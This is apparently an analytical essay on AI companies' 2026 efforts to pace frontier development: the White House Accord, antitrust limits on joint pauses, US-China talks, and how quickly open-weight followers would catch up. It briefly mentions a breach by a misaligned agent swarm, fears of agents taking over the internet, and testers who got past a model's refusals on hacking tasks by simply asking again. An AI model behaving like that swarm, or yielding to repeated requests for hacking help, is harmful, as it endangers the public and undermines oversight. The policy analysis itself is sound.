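On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer because AI was helping to build its successors. The Hugging Face breach also worried him. He feared that within six to twelve months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

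He proposed three steps, which he thought need not come strictly in order:

- Every frontier developer gives independent evaluators continuing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety work and report incidents.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law requires it.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

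Amodei committed Anthropic to the evaluators regardless of what its rivals did. Evaluators don't slow anyone down by themselves, but they can verify that a company is keeping a promise to slow down. They could also help rivals learn of secret progress sooner, as Fudenberg and Koh suggested, but only if the evaluators shared some of what they saw with people outside the company.

According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei thought the easiest global agreement to reach would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. He thought a requirement to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. He argued that slowing progress from extremely fast to somewhat fast would give up little strategic advantage.

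The heads of the other leading developers endorsed the essay within nine hours. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after it appeared. Musk had not joined earlier calls for an industry-wide slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier, and Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work.

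Altman also said that OpenAI would accept embedded evaluators. This is some evidence that one company's restraint can spread, at least when it requires little sacrifice. Amodei calls his theory of how this happens a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He writes that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. This mechanism works best for practices that help recruit scarce engineers, and is less likely to persuade a company to give up its competitive position.

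Amodei acknowledges that a company that leads sets a stronger example but also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic's racing pushes its rivals to race too. He also argues that, by Amodei's own account, a company can still set an example from second place.

### A dare, and a disagreement

That night David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know the companies' appeal was an election-season stunt or an attempt to shape regulation for their own benefit.

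A company that refuses to slow down alone may still be sincere, since a sincere player would also refuse in a prisoner's dilemma or in a stag hunt with an untrustworthy partner. But Sacks had challenged two leading companies at once, and each had just heard the other endorse the same idea. They could slow down together without a law if they trusted each other and had enough of a lead over everyone else. Amodei argued that even if companies in all the democracies slowed down together, Chinese projects would pull ahead if the slowdown exceeded those companies' lead over China.

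The American companies didn't all agree either. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), although Meta's chief scientist had signed the July statement. OpenAI said it would work with other developers with or without government support, and would advocate international rules on when development should slow or stop. So even if Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Musk's company had all been ready to slow down, at least one strong domestic rival, Meta, had not agreed to do the same.

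### When cooperation is illegal

A joint slowdown might also break American competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they treat some agreements as illegal *per se*, regardless of any justification. A pact among competitors to limit output is a standard example. Felstead explains that a joint pause looks much like one, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

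Even a court that weighed the benefits might not count safety as one of them. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the defence as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks courts might be more sympathetic when the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders, but a company's lawyers would still worry about years of litigation and triple damages.

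The legal risk depends on how the developers arrange a pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that when a developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, that developer should pause, and others should then pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If the companies each sign a contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger the pauses, the arrangement is harder to defend. A formal pact among the companies is the riskiest. Commitments, notifications, inspections and penalties make a pause more likely to last, but a plaintiff could use them as evidence of an illegal agreement.

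This obstacle probably matters more as the number of developers grows. Two companies might be able to coordinate a slowdown just by watching each other, as some pairs of sellers coordinated in Huck and colleagues' experiments. Five companies would be more likely to need an explicit agreement, which the law may forbid.

A statute requiring developers to pause would largely remove the antitrust problem, because developers who obeyed it would not be conspiring. Approval from officials would not be enough, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that oil companies accused of fixing prices could not defend themselves by showing that government employees had known about the scheme and gone along with it.

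However, competition law does not excuse everything the companies have failed to do, because each can slow down, invite evaluators or delay a model on its own. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his new name for artificial intelligence, with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Nvidia mainly supplies chips to the others, so an industry-wide slowdown could reduce its sales.

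*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the four layers of controls in the accord. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and prevent the models from hacking into other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, and so should an independent outside auditor or evaluator. A committee of the company's board should oversee the whole process and make sure the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

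Such audits can catch dangerous mistakes, but in Gan's race model each company can still go as fast as before. The accord sets no limit on speed and no penalty for breaking it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, notes that it creates no legally binding rules.

No Chinese company signed the accord, and neither did smaller American developers such as Thinking Machines, although its chief scientist had signed the July statement. Meta did sign, although it opposed a coordinated slowdown. This suggests that dropping any limit on speed made wider participation possible, just as the Partial Test Ban became possible when the nuclear powers stopped trying to ban underground tests.

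The signatories interpreted the accord differently. Amodei called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), while Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility for safety. The text mentions that laws or regulations may eventually make sense. On the day its president signed the accord, OpenAI announced products designed to let AI act more independently.

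### Washington, Beijing and a proposal from London

A few days earlier, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the American and Chinese governments had agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) refers to "SI incidents", and the announcement from China's State Council refers to "AI incidents". "SI" is Trump's preferred name for the technology, so the term doesn't limit the American version to superhuman systems.

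The two governments also established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and planned the next exchange for November. Before the summit, economic officials had discussed sharing information about AI risks and warning each other of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

Neither sentence about the channel defines an incident or requires a country to report one. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. A hotline could help the two countries manage an accident and avoid mistaking it for an attack, but it wouldn't show either government whether the other is secretly racing. It also resembles the first stage of Scher and colleagues' path to a treaty, in which hotlines and reporting come long before any binding limits.

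*China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that Xi called for human control of AI without offering to slow it down, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity. Berkowitz found no similar movement in China when the American companies endorsed pacing in September. The nearest Chinese equivalent to the White House Accord dates from December 2024, when 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed voluntary commitments on testing, safety teams and transparency. These commitments also set no limit on how fast companies could develop AI.

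The American proposals gave Beijing little reason to offer more. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its restrictions on chip exports, which would protect the lead that makes an American slowdown safer. From Beijing's side, the proposal resembles the Baruch Plan, because China would accept limits while the United States kept its advantage. A Chinese company could therefore take the danger seriously and still reject the terms.

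Britain has proposed involving more countries. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He said in an announcement from his office that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

The G20 includes the United States, China and three of the four countries that Babic and Wong named as having AI ambitions of their own (France, India and Saudi Arabia, but not Israel). Its 21 members, including the European Union and the African Union, decide by consensus. If each were independently 95 percent likely to accept a text, all of them would accept it only about a third of the time. Negotiators could improve those odds by weakening the text, but weaker principles would do less to restrain the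 leaders.

### Did anybody slow down?

The clearest case of voluntary slowing came in November, when Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of building a large model. In his second essay, Amodei said the company wanted time to improve alignment and secure the model's weights, the numbers someone would need to copy it. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic was willing to extend it.

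Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The evaluation organisation METR has found that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every four months. On that trend, being six weeks behind would reduce the length of tasks a company's models can complete by about a fifth.

Gan's model implies a smaller commercial sacrifice. If three companies are level and one arrives six weeks late, its chance of commercial leadership falls from 33 to 31 percent. The actual loss could be larger if being first matters more than Gan assumes, or smaller if Anthropic uses its computing power for other research in the meantime. Investors didn't seem alarmed. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early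 trading after the announcement, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the voluntary wait hopelessly inadequate and asks what it would achieve over six more generations of models. The waits would total 12 weeks, compared with 12 to 18 months under Amodei's proposal. These totals are upper limits on the delay, since researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait.

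The Hugging Face breach had earlier forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, Altman said, according to Axios, which didn't say how long the pause lasted. OpenAI also deactivated one of the models involved, an internal research prototype it had never intended to release. This restraint followed an accident and didn't depend on what rivals did. Altman later postponed OpenAI's stock market listing, saying the company had too much safety work to do, but a company can stay private without slowing its AI development.

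All this evidence comes from the companies' own statements, and none of it shows that the frontier as a whole advanced more slowly. A steady flow of new models wouldn't prove that nobody was holding back, either. Altman defines pacing as going more slowly than a company otherwise could, and outsiders can't observe how fast it would have gone. Embedded evaluators might be able to tell, if companies let them compare research plans with what happened.

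### Promises, offers and orders

The government imposed the strongest constraint on any American developer. In the two months before the July statement, the Trump administration restricted several frontier models. According to Nolan, Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These orders applied to models the companies had already built, so they limited access without directly limiting development.

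| Act | What it was | Whose cooperation it needed | Was it legally binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's remark in January | Conditional offer | Every company and country | No |
| Anthropic's offer in June | Conditional offer | Developers near the frontier, in several countries | No |
| July statement | Request for tools | The US government and others | No |
| Release restrictions in summer | Government orders | Nobody else's | Yes, but not on development |
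| Embedded evaluators | Pledge | Nobody else's | No |
| White House Accord | Joint pledge | Six companies | No |
| Incident channel | Agreement to communicate | Two governments | No limits on AI |
| Anthropic's six-week delay | Action | Nobody else's | No |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Pledge | Nobody else's | No |
| Manchester Compact | Proposal | The members of the G20 | Not yet agreed |

The actions in the table that came closest to limiting the speed of AI development were small ones that Anthropic could take alone. The largest offers depended on so many others joining that nobody ever had to act on them. Treaty models predict something like this when there are many rivals, but the pattern doesn't show which companies would have kept their word if the others had joined.

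### Two readings of the companies' motives

On the charitable reading, the companies are players in a stag hunt who fear the danger but can't trust enough of the others to cooperate. This explains why Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment in February and called for a verified pause in June. It also fits some positions that could cost Anthropic money. Amodei wants states to be free to pass stricter rules than any federal law, and Mowshowitz quotes him arguing that obeying the federal law should not protect companies from lawsuits. A company that wanted regulation only to protect itself would probably ask for the opposite.

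Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to commercial ambition. He thinks Anthropic is winning the race and argues that all its proposals benefit the company. Rules requiring practices that Anthropic already follows would burden its rivals more. A slowdown that applied equally to everyone would also tend to preserve the current ranking, with Anthropic at or near the top.

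Karpf is particularly doubtful about embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that governments require banks to admit those supervisors and can fine the banks heavily. An evaluator whom a company has invited may hope for a much better-paid job there. He thinks embedded evaluators could end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron.

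The timing also supports the suspicion. The September endorsements came 51 days before the midterm elections, while members of Congress were demanding action. Berkowitz suggests that supporting a slowdown may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it didn't choose. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. But a company can fear both a catastrophe and a badly written law, and either fear would often lead it to make the same public statement.

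Anthropic's six-week delay is better evidence of sincerity than any endorsement because it required a sacrifice. It partly answered Sacks's dare, but no rival delayed as well. Suspicion about motives also makes restraint harder, because a developer that regards its rivals' promises as a commercial trick has little reason to slow down alongside them. A common rule with inspections and penalties would depend less on motives, since it would bind insincere companies too.

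## Measured leads: how long a small club could slow down before others catch up

Amodei thinks companies in the democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. The same limit would apply to any club of leading developers. Once others catch up, the members must either speed up again or let the outsiders take the lead.

Recent measurements put the best followers two to ten months behind the leaders, depending on what researchers compare. Amodei's limit, that a club can slow down by no more than its lead, is exactly right if followers keep their pace when the leaders slow down. But followers learn a good deal from the leaders, so a club could probably slow down by more than that, perhaps by twice its lead.

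### How far behind the followers are

Most measurements use open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. The best ones now come from Chinese companies.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by finding the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model scored at least as high on an index of AI benchmarks. On 3 December the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

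A lag of this kind grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. Even that overstates how far behind Moonshot was. It had launched the model on 24 October, according to 佘's *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site ifeng, so the lag at launch was 53 days.

The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes backward-looking gaps from forward-looking ones. Raschka's gap is backward-looking, because it measures how long ago the leaders were where the followers are now. A club needs to know the forward-looking gap, which is how long the followers will take to reach where the leaders are now. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 31 points behind the best proprietary model in December, and the two gaps are equal only if Moonshot gains those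 points as fast as the leaders did.

The lag also varies with the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page from a research group that tracks AI progress, lists these results.

| Published | What Epoch AI tested | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Overall capability | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Overall capability | 4 months |
| September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
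| October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

The cybersecurity figure comes from Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which combines several hacking tests into one index. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160. OpenAI's best model had scored 157 in March and 162 in April. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

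The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar lag with an earlier model, GLM-5.2. On 70 short tasks in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the model matched closed models released four months before it. On longer simulated attacks against company networks, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. Through most of 2025, open-weight models had been six to ten months behind.

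Other estimates compare countries. Epoch AI reports that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months on its overall index since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Dan Wang puts the gap at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026).

### Why the measurements differ

All these figures compare models that people outside the companies could test. As Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If leaders keep a finished model private for four months and followers for one, a measured lag of three months means a real lead of six. If followers hold their models back for longer than leaders do, the real lead is shorter than the measured one. Members of a club would know how long they had held back their own models but could only guess about other developers.

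Benchmarks can also make followers look closer to the leaders than they are, because developers can tune a model to well-known tests more easily than to secret ones. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds open models four to six months behind on the public ones but eight to ten months behind on the private ones.

The gap also seems wider on real work. Researchers at Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from their own jobs, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. According to Mantell and Stewart, the best closed models did well on clearly defined tasks like coding and data analysis, while open-weight models struggled even with those. AI research is the work that matters most to a club, because a follower that can automate it may speed up. A three-month lag on public benchmarks is therefore probably closer to the short end of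 the range for the real lead than to the middle.

### Copying from the leaders

Followers do all this with far less computing power. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it as two of the main Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), put together. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers three ways followers can make up for this. They can have better ideas, reproduce the leaders' ideas, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models (distillation).

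Reproducing an idea is easier once someone has shown it works. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released the first reasoning model, several other companies released their own within months, some trained with several times less computing power. But followers still have to work out which details matter and then run their own training, which might take another three months.

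Distillation probably helps followers more. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens (short pieces of text) from Claude, and Epoch AI says about 4 billion are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 model into a smaller one. Epoch guesses from patchy evidence that distillation can reduce the computing power a developer needs several-fold, but not tenfold. Much smaller copies lose a lot of ability. R1 correctly answers 71.5 percent of a set of hard science questions, compared with 49.1 percent for a distilled version with 7 billion parameters. Distilled models may also do better on benchmarks than in general use, which is another reason to distrust a short measured lag.

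Because followers copy the club's work, the club has some influence over their speed. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because the Chinese companies would have less capable models to distil from and worse algorithms and models to steal. It puts the raw American lead at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American development halted.

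### The arithmetic of catching up

Let L be the club's lead, in months of progress at full speed. If the club moves at a speed s and the followers at a higher speed f, where full speed is 1, the followers gain f − s months of progress each month. They draw level after

L/(f − s) months.

If a club with a three-month lead slows to half speed while the followers stay at full speed, the followers catch up in 3/(1 − 0.5), or six months. If the followers depend partly on the leaders and slow to three-quarters speed, they need 3/(0.75 − 0.5), or twelve months. Nobody has measured these assumed speeds, though the fairly steady lag of recent years suggests that followers match the leaders' speed when nobody is holding back.

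One simple possibility is that a fixed share, d, of followers' speed comes from the leaders. If the club slows to a fraction s of full speed, followers then move at 1 − d(1 − s) of full speed, which is 0.75 when d and s are both one half. The table shows how long followers take to catch up with a club that has a three-month lead.

| Club's speed | Followers independent (d = 0) | Followers half dependent (d = ½) |
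|---|---|---|
| 0 (complete halt) | 3 months | 6 months |
| 0.5 | 6 months | 12 months |
| 0.75 | 12 months | 24 months |
| Total delay at any of these speeds | 3 months | 6 months |

The last row shows how far the club has fallen behind where it would have been at full speed. At half speed for six months, for example, it makes three months of progress and loses three. A slower club loses more progress each month but gets caught sooner. These two effects cancel, so the total delay is L/(1 − d) whatever speed the club chooses.

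If followers are fully independent, the club can delay by its lead, L, as Amodei assumed. If half of their speed comes from the leaders (d = 1/2), it can delay by twice its lead. The AI Futures Project's estimates imply that d is between one third and two thirds. One half is a reasonable middle value, but it is based on the group's judgment rather than an experiment.

Theft could wipe out the lead. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published by the research organisation Forethought, calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal model weights or copy algorithms overnight. The AI Futures Project also thinks American companies are far from secure against foreign governments. If they raced to build very capable systems, China might have the same systems soon afterwards. They might end up with a larger lead by slowing down and improving their security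 in the meantime than by racing.

### If followers innovate alone

One objection is that followers with less to copy will do more research of their own. The share d would then fall during a slowdown, and the club would have less time than the table suggests.

佘 points out that Moonshot improved its model after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation. Moonshot credits the earlier Kimi K3's gains to its own innovations, including a new optimiser and attention mechanism. By Raschka's count, the lag fell from 95 days when K3's weights came out to 64 for K3.1 Pro. This is some evidence of independence, though Moonshot has an interest in saying that it didn't copy, and it may have collected outputs before the defences improved.

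Epoch AI doubts that developers with little computing power can generally innovate more than those with a lot. Companies use most of their computing power for experiments, and many of the biggest advances, such as reasoning models, came from the richest laboratories. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart and could do research roughly 1.9 times as fast from the same starting point. A Chinese company that caught up would therefore advance at about 53% of the American company's full speed.

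Distillation can bring a follower close to the club's best models, but the follower needs its own discoveries to go much further. A rival can hurt a company selling AI just by catching up. The danger of losing control depends more on whether anyone goes beyond the level at which the club is holding back, which might take followers considerably longer than catching up.

The number of developers also affects the size of the lead. Parrack puts America's total advantage in computing power at about nine to one, but considers a case where China pools its share and American companies don't. If five American companies split their country's total equally, each would have only 1.8 times as much as a single Chinese project.

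### What control of chips adds

A club that controls the supply of chips can directly slow the developers trying to catch up. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China.

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a range from 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye identified the site's cooling units in satellite images and worked out how much heat the units could remove, and so how much power the computers inside could use. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips filled the buildings. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee,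 has about 14 times as much computing power.

Parrack's figures imply that research speed rises roughly with the square root of computing power. If that holds, halving the followers' computing power would cut their speed to about 70% of normal. They would then take 15 months instead of six to catch a club that has a three-month lead and moves at half speed. Cutting their computing power to a quarter would slow them to about half speed, the same as the club, and they would never catch up.

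Restrictions on new chips could take effect fairly quickly. Bogaart and colleagues report that additions to the world's AI computing capacity are doubling every nine months. At that rate, about half of the total is less than nine months old, and a developer that can't buy new chips loses half of its share in nine months. It keeps its existing chips, though, and may find others.

Huawei is the main alternative supplier. It had sold about 907,000 of its Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026, each with roughly three quarters of an H100's performance. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia. They expect its products to improve substantially by 2030 but think it unlikely to catch up, because export controls limit its ability to expand. The controls help the club only while its members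 keep them in place.

Renting chips from foreign cloud companies is a larger gap in the controls for now. Chinese users will have access this year to foreign cloud computing equivalent to about 1 million H100s, and to 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to a South China Morning Post story cited in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). This year's figure is about twelve times the capacity of Huawei's Inner Mongolian site. Cloud companies could cut off rented chips at once, which no government can do to chips that a Chinese company owns, so a club that wanted to slow Chinese developers quickly would probably start with rentals.

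Cheaper AI weakens the lever more gradually. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that training the world's best model is enormously expensive, but matching it six months later is cheap. They expect this to continue because algorithms keep improving and each further gain in capability takes a disproportionate amount of computing power. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of using a model to reach a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Training costs may be falling more slowly.

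If the computing power needed to train a system of a given capability did fall 13-fold a year, however, an outsider with a ninth of the leaders' computing power could reach any given level about ten months after them, and one with a hundredth could do so after about 22 months. Chip controls can delay outsiders, but if a capability is dangerous in itself, the club needs to have found a defence before outsiders build a system that has it.

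### Why nobody can recall published weights

A company that offers its model only through its own service can monitor and ban users, or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can copy them, remove the safeguards and run the model in private. AISI describes the resulting risk of misuse as irreversible. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got around the refusals just by asking again a few times.

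Published models are also cheap to run. One long simulated attack cost AISI's testers about $85 with either of two Claude models and an estimated $1.19 with V4-Pro, though V4-Pro didn't get as far. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

A club has to decide what to publish before it decides how fast to go. If a member releases the weights of a strong model, followers can build on it and distil from it, and the club can't stop them by closing their accounts. If members stop publishing, their older models and outsiders' models remain available. Chip controls still limit how many copies of those models outsiders can run and how much further they can train them, but they can't remove capabilities that are already available.

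### Three possible clubs

No American company could form a club alone, because their leads over one another are so small that a company slowing down alone can lose its place within weeks. In October, the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were within three points of each other on Epoch AI's overall index. By comparison, the average open-weight lag of four months was equivalent to eight points.

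If Chinese developers were independent, all the leading American companies together could delay for four to eight months. The AI Futures Project's estimate is about a year. Anthropic's six-week delay would fit easily within either period if the other companies matched it, but the 12 to 18 month wait under Amodei's proposed law might use up all of that time.

A year could still be worth having. In the worked example that gave Gan's model its 75 percent risk, the AI Futures Project supposes that American regulation could reduce the risk to around 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. That is a large reduction, but the remaining risk is still enormous. The regulation would also have to cover American companies that publish their models' weights, such as Amazon.

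If the American and Chinese leaders slowed down together, the strongest followers would be inside the club. The AI Futures Project thinks an international agreement could provide years and potentially decades of extra time. The club's lead over everyone else is harder to measure, because nobody else is trying as hard. Scher and colleagues guessed that it was a couple of years. scaling01 thinks Europe has the money and talent to compete but has shown no serious interest, which could change if the two leaders stopped advancing. About 18 percent of the computing power added since 2022 is outside both countries. And thanks to Moonshot, a company in France or India can already start from roughly where the best public American models were in September.

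Control of chips would help either club, but the measured American lead already includes the effect of American restrictions on chip sales to China, so only tighter restrictions would extend it. The most obvious step would be to end Chinese access to foreign cloud computing, though that would also give Beijing less reason to join.

A joint club could deny outsiders both Nvidia's and Huawei's chips, as long as Taiwan and the other suppliers cooperated. Outsiders would have only the chips they already owned and the models that nobody could take back. This might delay them for several years, but if algorithms kept improving, even a small stock of old chips could eventually be enough to catch up.
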